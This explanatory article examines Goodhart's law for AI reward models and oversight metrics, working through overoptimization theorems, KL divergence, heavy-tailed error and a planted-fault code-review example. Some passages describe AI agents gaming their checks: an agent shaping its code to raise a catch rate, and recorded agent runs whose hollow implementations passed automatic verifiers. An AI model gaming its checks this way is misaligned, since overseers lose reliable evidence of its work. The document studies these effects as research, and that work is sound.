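# When optimizing a proxy lowers the thing it stands for, and what this implies for measures of AI oversight

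## Proxies, targets and measures of oversight

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its connection with the thing it measures once people use it to guide decisions. The social scientist Donald Campbell described the effect in 1969, as did the economist Charles Goodhart in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

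AI developers face this problem when they train models. They want a model to be helpful and accurate, but checking this takes careful human work, so they train the model to raise a score that is easier to obtain. With enough training, the score can keep rising while the model's quality drops, and researchers have studied when this happens through theorems and experiments. Researchers now also score how well people or monitoring software supervise an AI system. Few studies have optimized such a score directly, so most claims about the effects of doing so are inferences from work on training rewards.

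### Targets, proxies and oversight

A *target* is what one actually wants, which papers also call the true goal, true utility or true reward. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for it. (In the famous sentence, "target" instead means the number one is trying to hit, which here is the proxy.) In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write the target as a function G(s) that assigns a value to every possible state s of a system, and the proxy as a function M(s). Whoever is in charge cannot observe G, so they act on M, for example by permitting only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high proxy scores. In this simple picture, raising c increases the pressure.

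*Guidance* means the instructions, ratings, corrections and approvals that developers or users give an AI system. An *overseer* is the person, team or model that checks and guides the system. There is less agreement on what good oversight is. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI output for errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes timing, and describes an effective overseer as one who recognizes when a piece of work needs closer evaluation and re-engages at that moment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a cross-disciplinary framework, describes oversight as a safety layer that ideally prevents unfavourable outcomes. An *oversight metric* is a number that scores how good the oversight or guidance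 is. It is always a proxy, because none of the things these papers describe is itself a number.

### A running example

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write changes to its software, and programmers review each change before release. The company secretly plants faults in some changes and scores the programmers by the share they catch. The target is to keep harmful faults from reaching users, and the proxy is the catch rate. The programmers are the *measured party*, meaning that the metric scores their behaviour and they can respond to the scoring.

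Some researchers test oversight by planting faults and counting how many are caught. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) compared human contractors with language models, including CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to criticize code, and the models caught many more of the inserted bugs. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), the checks on an AI-written scientific toolkit stopped 64 of 65 planted defects. That benchmark also contained 69 changes without a planted defect. A catch rate should be read alongside results on such changes, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches 100% of planted faults. The researchers also examined the reasons given for rejection. The pipeline's "co-lead" rejected 46 of the changes with planted defects, 44 because of the planted defect and two for some other reason.

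False alarms are an *unmentioned attribute* of the bare catch rate, meaning that they matter for the target but do not enter the proxy. Volume is another. If the agent introduces 100 harmful faults a month and the programmers catch 90%, ten reach users. If the agent's output then grows tenfold and the catch rate stays at 90%, 100 reach users. Chan and colleagues would say that oversight demand has grown. In their account, the quantity that matters is the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved.

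A measure closer to the target would compare the defects reviewers found with those that surfaced later. Chan and colleagues propose such retrospectives and rate them the most laborious of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies. People often settle for a worse proxy because it takes less work to measure. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives the example of counting a programmer's lines of code, which is easier than judging how well the code performs. Counting reviews would take a company less work than a retrospective, but a raw count is weak evidence that a person looked at the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that AI agents, alone or together with humans, do most of the reviewing when AI-written code changes are reviewed at all.

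### Ratings, reward-model accuracy and catch rates

Three kinds of number in this literature are easy to confuse because they all concern the quality of feedback. Asking what changes when someone raises each number helps to tell them apart.

When a programmer gives the agent's work four stars out of five, the rating also serves as guidance, because training on such ratings changes the agent. People cannot rate millions of outputs, so developers usually train a *reward model* on human judgements to predict how good an output is, then optimize the agent against its predictions.

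A reward model's accuracy measures the quality of the guidance it gives an agent. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) generated 100,000 comparisons between pairs of responses, held back 10% of them, and tested their reward models on that 10%. A larger reward model decided each comparison and served as the *gold standard*, the score an experimenter treats as the target when checking the proxy. Optimizing accuracy means changing the reward model or picking a different one. The agent's behaviour changes only when it starts training against that reward model.

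The catch rate measures how well the overseer finds faults, and it can diverge from both of the other measures. A reward model might predict the programmers' ratings almost perfectly while the programmers themselves miss most of the faults, because it has learned to miss them too. A programmer who catches every planted fault may still give vague or erratic ratings from which a reward model learns little.

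In most experiments on overoptimization, the proxy being optimized is a rating or a reward model's prediction of one. Applying their results to accuracy scores or catch rates requires a separate argument.

### Who could push the catch rate up

The programmers can read more carefully, which serves the target, or they can learn what planted faults tend to look like and search for those. Their managers control staffing, so they can give reviewers more time. More importantly, they also control the test, so they can plant easier faults.

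The agent controls the code that contains the faults. If its training rewarded a high catch rate, it might learn to write plainer code, where any fault stands out, or code where only the kind of fault the company plants stands out. Finally, the company could run an automated search over review procedures. The search would draft checklists, time limits and instructions for a monitoring model, try each combination on the planted faults, and keep whichever scored highest. This would change the procedure without changing anyone's motives, so any damage would come from selection. Programmers whose bonus depends on the catch rate are responding to an incentive, which economists explain with a separate theory.

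### How to quantify optimization pressure

Papers on language models usually measure pressure by *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which expresses how far the optimized system's output distribution has moved from the *reference policy*, the behaviour of the system before optimization. For a reference policy π_ref and an optimized policy π,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

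The divergence is zero when the two policies behave identically. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. OpenAI describes a special case in a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law. If one keeps drawing from the reference policy until an output lands in a chosen subset, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability. Restricting a system to a set of outputs it would have produced one time in four therefore gives a divergence of log 4, or 1.39 nats.

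The simplest way to apply pressure is *best-of-n*: draw n outputs from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence has a standard formula,

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

If no two outputs tie, we can replace each output's score with its rank u in the reference distribution, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so that ordinary draws are uniform. The largest of n uniform draws lies below u with probability uⁿ, so it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which equals log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula log n − (n−1)/n.

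The formula gives 2.303 − 0.900 = 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.91 nats for n = 1,000, so a hundred times as many candidates yield only about four times the divergence. In OpenAI's special case, 1.40 nats corresponds to a subset with a probability of about one in four, and 5.91 nats to one in about 370. Reaching 10 nats requires an n of around 60,000, so when OpenAI wants to optimize harder, it typically uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself over many steps.

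If the company's automated search draws 1,000 review procedures from some generator and keeps the best scorer, it has applied at most 5.91 nats of optimization. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers state it as an equality. The bound is close when the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats, but it can be far off otherwise. If a system has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, best-of-n can at most return the good one every time. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

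KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) lists a bound of n − 1 − log n for the reverse order, which is about 992 nats at n = 1,000. KL works for comparing a mild and a strong run of one method. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, and they advise against using it to compare the two. In practice, nobody can calculate KL for the programmers and their managers, because nobody has a probability distribution over how a review team would otherwise have behaved. "More pressure" on people has to mean something looser, such as a bigger bonus.

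### What can happen to the target

As optimization pressure grows, the target may keep rising, level off, or fall. *Overoptimization* is the range in which the proxy score still rises while the target falls. A target can fall from its peak and still be higher than it was at the start, so a company that has overoptimized its catch rate may still be better off than one that never scored its reviewers.

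Majka and El-Mhamdi give formal versions of these outcomes. They take the expected target among cases whose proxy score exceeds a threshold m, written E[G | M > m], and raise m to its limit. The result is "no Goodhart" if the expected target rises to its maximum and the proxy stays positively correlated with the target among the selected cases. It is "benign" if the expected target rises to its maximum even though that correlation falls to zero. It is "weak" if the expected target stays below some ceiling short of its maximum, and "strong" if the expected target falls to its minimum. These labels fit the three outcomes only roughly, because a target that peaks and then settles halfway back down counts as weak.

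In the benign case, selecting review procedures by catch rate can still work even when catch rate is uncorrelated with the faults that reach users among the top-scoring procedures. If the company found no such correlation among its ten best-scoring procedures, that would not show that the selection had achieved nothing. This application to oversight scores is an inference from the mathematics.

The outcome depends a good deal on whether the measurement error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results in which optimization stays useful as long as the target has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the target's.

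### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant classify Goodhart effects by how the link between proxy and target breaks. They count any collapse of the statistical relationship under optimization as a Goodhart effect, so one can occur without the target falling.

In the *regressional* mechanism, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error, because a high score usually reflects both a high target value and some luck. The programmers with last quarter's best catch rates are partly the most skilled and partly those who happened to get easy faults. Gao and colleagues show that when the target G and the error are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score raises the target by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)) points on average, or half a point if the two variances are equal. The target rises more slowly than the score but keeps rising, so this kind of error cannot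 explain a decline.

In the *extremal* case, selection pushes the system into a region where the relationship between proxy and target no longer holds, either because people had fitted it only to ordinary cases or because different processes govern the extremes. Catch rate may track real protection among reviews of ordinary length, but a procedure with a near-perfect catch rate might take a whole day per change and leave most changes unreviewed. Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to account for most of the decline in their experiments.

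*Causal* effects arise when the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the connection between proxy and target. If the company gives reviewers a checklist of the fault types it plants, catch rates rise without reviewers becoming more attentive in general, so a high catch rate is no longer good evidence of attentiveness. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith and the company understands the original relationship correctly.

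The *adversarial* mechanism needs a second party with its own goals. That party may exploit a metric it knows others will use, or the incentive attached to the metric may give it a reason to. For example, programmers paid a bonus for catching planted faults might tell each other how to recognize them and approve everything else without checking it. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that their results might not hold for systems that can.

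Later writers use the same names more loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses "extremal" to mean that optimization past a threshold makes the target worse, and applies the label to 2,243 recorded agent runs in which hollow implementations satisfied an automatic verifier. This definition describes an outcome, which more than one of the mechanisms in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme could produce.

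## Proofs that optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually lowers the target

A catch rate omits false alarms and the volume of code, and most metrics a company could realistically collect omit something. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved that, under certain conditions, optimizing a proxy with any such omission is ruinous in the long run. Their proxy measures everything it includes without error. The damage comes from competition for limited resources, not from the measurement error that causes it in statistical models of Goodhart effects.

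### The model and a small example

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute the designer cares about. The target is a utility function U(s) that is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute is better if the others stay the same. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost function that is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute s_i also has a lower bound b_i, called its floor.

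The proxy Ũ depends on only J of the L attributes, and it is continuous and strictly increasing in those J. The other attributes are unmentioned. An optimizer starts from some state and moves continuously through feasible states. Beyond this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that the proxy score eventually gets as high as the feasible states permit, or grows without limit if there is no maximum.

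The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), gives an example small enough to work by hand. There are two attributes, x and y, both with a floor of zero. The target is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the constraint is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20,

so each further unit of an attribute costs twice as much as the one before. The best feasible state has x = y ≈ 3.32 and a target of about 6.64. An optimizer that cares only about x ends in the corner where y = 0. There 2ˣ = 19, so x ≈ 4.25, and the target is also about 4.25.

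Suppose the optimizer starts at (3, 3), which uses 16 of the 20 units of budget. The table follows one route it could take.

| Step | Proxy x | Unmentioned y | Target x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spend the unused budget on x | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Move budget from y to x | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Move more budget | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| y reaches its floor | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The target rises at first because there is spare budget, then falls. The last quarter-point increase in x lowers y by two points.

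If the optimizer starts at (2, 2), where the target is 4, it can first raise x to 4 without changing y. This raises the target to 6, and the same descent then lowers it to 4.25. Both routes include overoptimization, but only the first leaves the designer worse off than at the start.

### Why unmentioned attributes end at their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove by contradiction (Theorem 1) that if the optimizer's path converges to a state s*, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum in s*. This covers the corner in this example and the equivalent corners when there are more attributes.

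1. Suppose some unmentioned attribute k is above its floor in s*.
2. Lower k slightly, without going past the floor. The proxy score does not change, because the proxy does not depend on k. The cost falls, because C is strictly increasing, so some budget becomes free.
3. Since C is continuous, the optimizer can spend the free budget on a small increase in some mentioned attribute j and still satisfy C(s) ≤ 0.
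4. The proxy is strictly increasing in j, so the new state has a higher proxy score than s*. But a path that maximizes the proxy cannot converge to a state that another feasible state beats.

These steps do not use the target U. As Neth points out, the theorem therefore also covers proxies that have no value in themselves and that people use only because they correlate with something valuable. For the same reason, the theorem does not establish that anything bad has happened, and Neth gives an example in which nothing has. Let the constraint be x + y ≤ 5, the target x + 2y and the proxy y. At the limit, each unit of x takes the place of a unit of y, which adds twice as much to the target, so the designer should want y to be as large as possible. The proxy omits x, which has value, but optimizing it does no harm because it also maximizes the target.

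### When the target must fall

To get from "the unmentioned attributes hit their floors" to "the designer loses", Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a condition on U and C together. They call optimization *u-costly* if every path that drives the proxy to its highest feasible value leaves the target at or below u. (If the proxy only keeps returning towards that value without settling there, the target need only keep returning to u or below.) Their Theorem 2 is an equivalence between two statements:

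- For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every number u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever the floor b_k is below B.

A set is compact here if it is closed and bounded. Continuity of U and C already makes this set closed, so the condition only requires it to be bounded. This means that moving far enough in any direction either violates the constraint on C or lowers U below u. The set in the first statement is defined without the floors, which enter only through B.

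To prove that the first statement implies the second, fix a level u and let p be the highest proxy score among feasible states worth at least u. Compactness guarantees that some state attains p. If k's floor is low enough, the trade from Theorem 1, which gives up a little of k for a little more of a mentioned attribute, turns that state into a feasible one that scores above p. An optimizer that maximizes the proxy must therefore eventually pass p for good, and every feasible state that scores above p is worth less than u.

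Neth's example satisfies the compactness condition, so we can use it to check the argument. Let u = 6. Among feasible states with a target of at least 6, the highest x is 4, at (4, 2). Since y can still fall from 2 to its floor of zero, the optimizer goes past x = 4, and from then on the target is below 6 whatever route it takes. For u = 4, the corresponding state is about (4.26, −0.26), which the floor rules out. The optimizer stops at (4.25, 0), where the target is still above 4. Here B is about −0.26, and the theorem guarantees a target of 4 or less only if y can fall below B.

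For the compactness condition itself, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a test in terms of *sensitivity*. The sensitivity of attribute i is (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i), or roughly how much utility one more unit of budget buys when spent on i. Proposition 1 gives three requirements that together suffice:

- Each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows, and tends to zero.
- U and C are both sums of separate terms, one per attribute.
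- ∂C/∂s_i stays above some fixed positive number for every i.

The first requirement captures diminishing returns or rising costs. In Neth's example, the sensitivity of x halves with every extra unit. The example fails the third requirement, because extra units of x add almost no cost when x is very negative, but the set is still bounded. The proposition's requirements are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

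### Content recommendation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks posts for users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the space in the interface. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking with high diversity and well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. As the system optimizes this proxy, utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens with every other pair of attributes, and with each pair utility eventually falls below its starting level.

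The loss in this example is limited, however. The best ranking has all four attributes at 5 and a utility of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, the optimizer ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1. Utility falls no further, because the cost function squares each attribute, so pushing diversity below zero would use up budget instead of freeing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute the decline to Theorem 2, but that theorem assumes a strictly increasing cost function, and this one is strictly increasing only while the attributes are positive. The theorem's conclusion that utility can become arbitrarily low therefore does not apply here.

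### Neth's objections and replacements

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons that pull in opposite directions.

Compactness is too weak to explain why using a proxy makes things worse in a particular case, because Theorem 2 does not specify where the floors are. The run from (2, 2) satisfies compactness and still ends above its starting value. In that run y could not drop below zero. If it could have dropped slightly further, the designer would have ended worse off than at the start.

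The compactness condition is also too strong, since it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If U has a lower bound, then for a low enough u every feasible state has a utility of at least u. The set of feasible states is unbounded, and therefore not compact, because one can keep lowering attributes without violating the resource constraint. Yet a proxy can fail badly even when utility has a lower bound. Neth replaces the target x + y with the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks states in the same order. Compactness now fails, but the optimizer starting from (3, 3) still ends up in the corner, and the target falls from about 0.998 to 0.986.

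This objection matters for oversight because the share of harmful faults that reviewers keep from users lies between 0 and 1. If a company takes that share as its target, compactness fails, so Theorem 2 does not prove that optimizing a catch rate must eventually be disastrous.

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, requires that in every feasible state that maximizes the target, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. Theorem 1 then implies that no state maximizes both the proxy and the target, but maximizing the proxy may still leave things better than they were.

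*Actual Balance* requires that some unmentioned attribute starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Combined with Theorem 1, it implies that optimizing the proxy eventually lowers the target below its starting value. In the two-attribute example, Minimal Balance holds because the best state has y ≈ 3.32. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2), which is worth only 4.

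Actual Balance already contains much of the conclusion. It assumes that losing the unmentioned attribute would be worse than the status quo, and Theorem 1 adds that an unlimited optimizer will lose it. People can at least examine this assumption in a particular case, and it needs less structure than compactness. Neth shows that the assumption depends only on how the target ranks states, so a company would not have to decide how many units of protection one outcome is worth.

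### Planted and unfamiliar faults

Neth's example fits the software company if x is the planted faults that reviewers catch, y is the attention they give to unfamiliar kinds of fault, and the budget is their time. Neth does not discuss AI oversight, and this reading is only an illustration, with arbitrary units and no data behind it.

A team at (3, 3) gives both tasks reasonable attention. If the company keeps rewarding only planted faults caught, the team ends with a slightly better catch rate and no attention left for unfamiliar faults. A team at (2, 2) has a lot of unused capacity. Scoring it on planted faults puts that capacity to use, and the team still ends up doing a little better than when it started. Whether the metric does lasting harm depends on how much unmeasured attention the team had to lose. A company whose reviewers already ignored unfamiliar faults would fail Actual Balance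 at the start, because y would be at its minimum.

The reading treats catching planted faults as valuable in itself, which is generous, because users gain nothing when a reviewer finds a fault that the company would have removed anyway. Catching planted faults is valuable because the same skill would catch real ones. If we count only y as the target, the target falls from 3 to 0 for the team at (3, 3), and Theorem 1 still applies because its proof doesn't use the target.

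The proof depends most on the assumption that time spent looking for unfamiliar faults could always go to planted ones. If careful reading catches both kinds at once, cutting back on unfamiliar faults frees no time, and the second step of the proof fails. Economists' multitask models similarly assume that tasks compete for effort, and they add a worker who chooses how to respond to pay.

### What "eventually" leaves open

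Both theorems describe what happens as optimization continues without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about the path an optimizer takes, so their results cover every optimizer but do not give rates of convergence. Neth states that one cannot say anything about these rates without substantive assumptions about the path.

In the table above, the target stays at or above its starting value until x reaches 4, which is 80% of the optimizer's maximum possible gain in x. A weak optimizer might stop well before that and never push the target below its starting value. On another route through the same feasible states, y could collapse first, lowering the target immediately. Neth's conditions allow both routes.

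The model also gives no way to convert time into KL divergence or into the n of best-of-n. If a company generates 1,000 review procedures and keeps the one with the best catch rate, it can't use Theorem 1 or 2 to determine whether that is a mild amount of optimization or far too much.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more recent proof that is similar but counts bits of information instead of attributes. It considers a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy defined over outcomes, and derives a minimum number of bits that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above a safety threshold. This minimum is roughly the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case the first choices turn out to be unattainable. The simplest version assumes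 that knowing the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which makes specification look harder than it may be. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of outcomes, and its bound has the same form. Marklund and colleagues also prove, under a mild condition, that however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy that improves on the starting point if it is optimized weakly enough.

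### Holding attributes fixed or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. For both, they assume that U and C are smooth, U is concave and C is convex, in addition to compactness.

The simpler one is to forbid the optimizer from changing any unmentioned attribute. The designer defines the proxy as the utility function with the unmentioned attributes fixed at their starting values. The proxy then equals the target in every state the optimizer can reach, so Proposition 2 follows almost immediately. In the two-attribute example, an optimizer that starts at (3, 3) and must keep y at 3 raises x to 3.58 and stops. The target ends at 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. But someone has to prevent changes to a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult to do robustly.

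The other remedy is to change the proxy along the way. At regular intervals of length δ, the designer looks at the state and either issues a new proxy or switches the optimizer off. This alone does not guarantee an improvement, because a sufficiently destructive optimizer could slightly increase an attribute the proxy includes while severely reducing one it omits, within any interval, however short. The best worst-case policy is therefore to switch the optimizer off immediately, for a gain of zero (Proposition 3).

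Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the optimizer is *efficient*. It may lower an unmentioned attribute to free up resources for the proxy, but it does not waste anything. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), an earlier write-up of the same proofs, describes such an optimizer as a robot that does not lower unmentioned attributes without a purpose. They then prove (Theorem 3) that if the designer builds the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivities at the current state, any efficient move near that state that raises the proxy also raises the target. Such a move shifts resources from attributes where they add little to the target to attributes where they add more, and the gain is proportional to the size of the step. The error from treating sensitivities as constant grows with the square of the step, so the gain exceeds the error when the step is small.

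At (4, 2) in the example, another unit of budget raises y four times as much as it would raise x, so the designer should switch the proxy from x to y. Moving one unit of budget from x to y then lowers x by about 0.09, raises y by about 0.32 and brings the target from 6 to 6.23. But the designer has to stop the optimizer in time. If it keeps optimizing y, it passes the best state and ends at (0, 4.25), which is exactly as bad as the other corner.

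Proposition 4 turns this into a limit on how fast the state can move between interventions. If the designer intervenes every δ units of time and the state moves at a rate of less than ε, the state moves less than εδ between interventions. Utility is certain to improve as long as that distance fits inside the neighbourhood from Theorem 3. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which can happen before the state reaches the optimum. The size of the neighbourhood depends on how quickly sensitivities change, so the designer must know this rate to work out how often to intervene. The guarantee also requires the optimizer to leave the designer's ability to intervene intact.

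Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. In Proposition 5, the proxy at each interval contains only the most and the least sensitive attribute, and the optimizer holds all others fixed. It repeatedly moves budget from the attribute where it is least useful to the one where it is most useful, until all sensitivities are equal. The process converges to the best feasible state. If there are only two attributes, however, the proxy contains both, so the remedy is the same as using the complete target.

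Neth objects that changing the proxy requires the same measurements whose absence made a proxy necessary. Different states call for different attributes in the proxy, so the designer must in principle be able to measure them all. Working out sensitivities requires knowledge of the true utility function. Proposition 5 also requires the optimizer to hold some attributes constant that may be impossible to observe. If a company could track how much attention its reviewers give to unfamiliar faults, it could include that in the score.

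This objection is strong against Proposition 5 and somewhat weaker against Theorem 3. When the proxy contains a single attribute, the designer only needs to know which attribute matters most at the moment. A manager could have a fair idea that reviewers are neglecting unfamiliar faults without being able to quantify it. It is harder to know how long the new proxy would remain safe. Neth's more modest suggestion amounts to stopping when things get worse, but even this requires knowing whether the target is rising or falling.

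### Proxies that leave nothing out

Even if the company measured everything that matters, it would still have to decide how much each attribute counts. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that increase in every attribute the target depends on but trade the attributes off at different rates than the target does. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of feasible states where no attribute can rise without another falling. When the set of feasible states is bounded, some proxy of this kind drives the target to a level η or below, whichever optimizer pursues it, exactly when the frontier contains a state where the target is at or below η. Including every attribute in the proxy guarantees that the optimizer ends up on the frontier, but it could end up at the point on the frontier where the target is lowest.

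In Neth's example, the frontier is the curve from (0, 4.25) to (4.25, 0), and the target is lowest on it at the two ends. A proxy of 20x + y includes both attributes but still leads the optimizer to (4.25, 0), the same point it would reach if the proxy ignored y. With 3x + y, the optimizer stops at about (3.91, 2.32), where the target is 6.23. That is below the maximum of 6.64 but above the 6 that the team started with at (3, 3). In this example, the team could therefore tolerate counting planted faults three times too heavily, but not twenty times. Cross and colleagues prove only that harmful weightings exist. Their model does not include a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce, which one would need to say how likely those weightings are.

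Cross and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about proxies that pass a test of agreement with the target. Suppose states are points in a bounded continuous space, and the target and proxy are both continuous and range from 0 to 1. A proxy passes the test if, on states drawn from some continuous distribution, it differs from the target by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β. However small α and β are, some proxy passes even though optimizing it without limit drives the target to its minimum. To construct one, they start with the target itself and add a very thin spike at the worst state, giving that state the highest proxy score. Random samples almost never land on the spike, but an optimizer eventually finds it. Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons is roughly this kind of check, so high accuracy on it cannot by itself rule out a collapse in the target. Cross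 and colleagues concede that their spiked proxy is not particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with the target.

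## Proofs based on random error and selection

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy leaves some attributes out but measures the rest exactly. Other proofs start from a proxy that covers the whole target and measures it with some error. They write the score as

M = G + ξ,

where G is the target and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. They mostly model optimization as selection: cases come from some distribution, and the optimizer keeps those with a high M. What a company gains by picking high scorers depends on whether very high scores come mostly from G or mostly from ξ.

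### Normal error

Suppose G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and their variances are 1 and σ². If the score is m, a target of g requires an error of m − g, so the density of g is proportional to

exp(−g²/2) × exp(−(m − g)²/(2σ²)).

Completing the square turns this into a normal density centred on

E[G | M = m] = m / (1 + σ²).

This is Gao and colleagues' formula with Var(G) set to 1, a straight line in m that never stops rising.

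Suppose the company's automated search draws 1,000 review procedures and keeps the one with the highest score, with σ = 1, so that half the variance in scores is error. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the winner's expected score is 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58, and its expected target is half that, 2.29. Selecting directly on G would give 3.24. Ten draws give an expected target of 1.09 and a million give 3.44, so the target grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, a pattern that also appears in experiments on reward models.

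The score and the target correlate at 0.71 across all procedures, but only at about 0.25 within the top 0.1% of scores. This is the benign case described earlier, because selecting for higher scores still raises the target on average.

### Heavy-tailed error

With normal error, a score of 10 usually comes from both a high target and a large error. A target of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as probable as a target of 0 with an error of 10. Normal densities fall so fast that one very extreme value is much rarer than two fairly extreme ones together.

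Heavy-tailed error reverses this. Suppose the error has density (2/π) / (1 + x²)², which also has mean zero and variance 1 but falls only with the fourth power of x. The target stays normal. The even split is now about 18,000 times *less* probable than a target of 0 with an error of 10. Numerical integration gives the expected target at each score:

| Score m | Expected target, normal error | Expected target, heavy-tailed error |
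|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

Up to a score of about 3, the expected target is no lower under the heavy-tailed error than under the normal one. At higher scores, the expected target under the heavy-tailed error falls back towards its average of zero. The highest-scoring of ten draws has an expected target of about 1.1 under either kind of error. The highest-scoring of 1,000 has an expected target of 2.29 under the normal error but only about 0.65 under the heavy-tailed one, so the larger search gives a worse result when the error is heavy-tailed.

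The target returns to its average because errors of 1,000 and 1,001 are almost equally common. A procedure with a target of 1 needs a slightly smaller error to reach a huge score than one with a target of 0, but is hardly more likely to reach it. Passing the threshold is therefore almost no evidence about G. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this for independent target and error when the target has a finite mean, the error is *subexponential*, and the target's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a factor proportional to the threshold. Subexponential is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them almost always accounts for it.

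If a proxy's error is independent of the target, selecting the cases whose proxy score passes a threshold cannot lower the average target, because a case with a higher target is always at least as likely to pass. The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) sets this result as an exercise.

### Weak and strong forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, compare several pairs of distributions, again mostly with independent errors. They look at the correlation between score and target among the top fraction α of scores as α shrinks. They call the effect weak if the correlation goes to zero, since further optimization is then useless, and strong if it turns negative, since further optimization then does harm.

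In the first example, the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. Above a certain proxy score, the correlation between proxy and target is exactly zero, and the expected target stays flat. This is because an exponential error known to exceed some value is expected to exceed it by the same amount, whatever that value is. Among very high scores, a higher score is therefore no sign of a better case. The expected target levels off just below 1 if errors are small, and close to 1/2, its overall average, if they are very large.

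When a power-law error exceeds a given level, the amount by which it exceeds that level is typically proportional to the level. Cases with a low target need a larger error to pass the threshold, so they tend to pass it by more. Among the cases that pass, those with the lowest targets therefore tend to have the highest scores, and the correlation between score and target can fall to about −1/2. As the threshold rises, the expected target first rises, then drops sharply and returns to 1/2.

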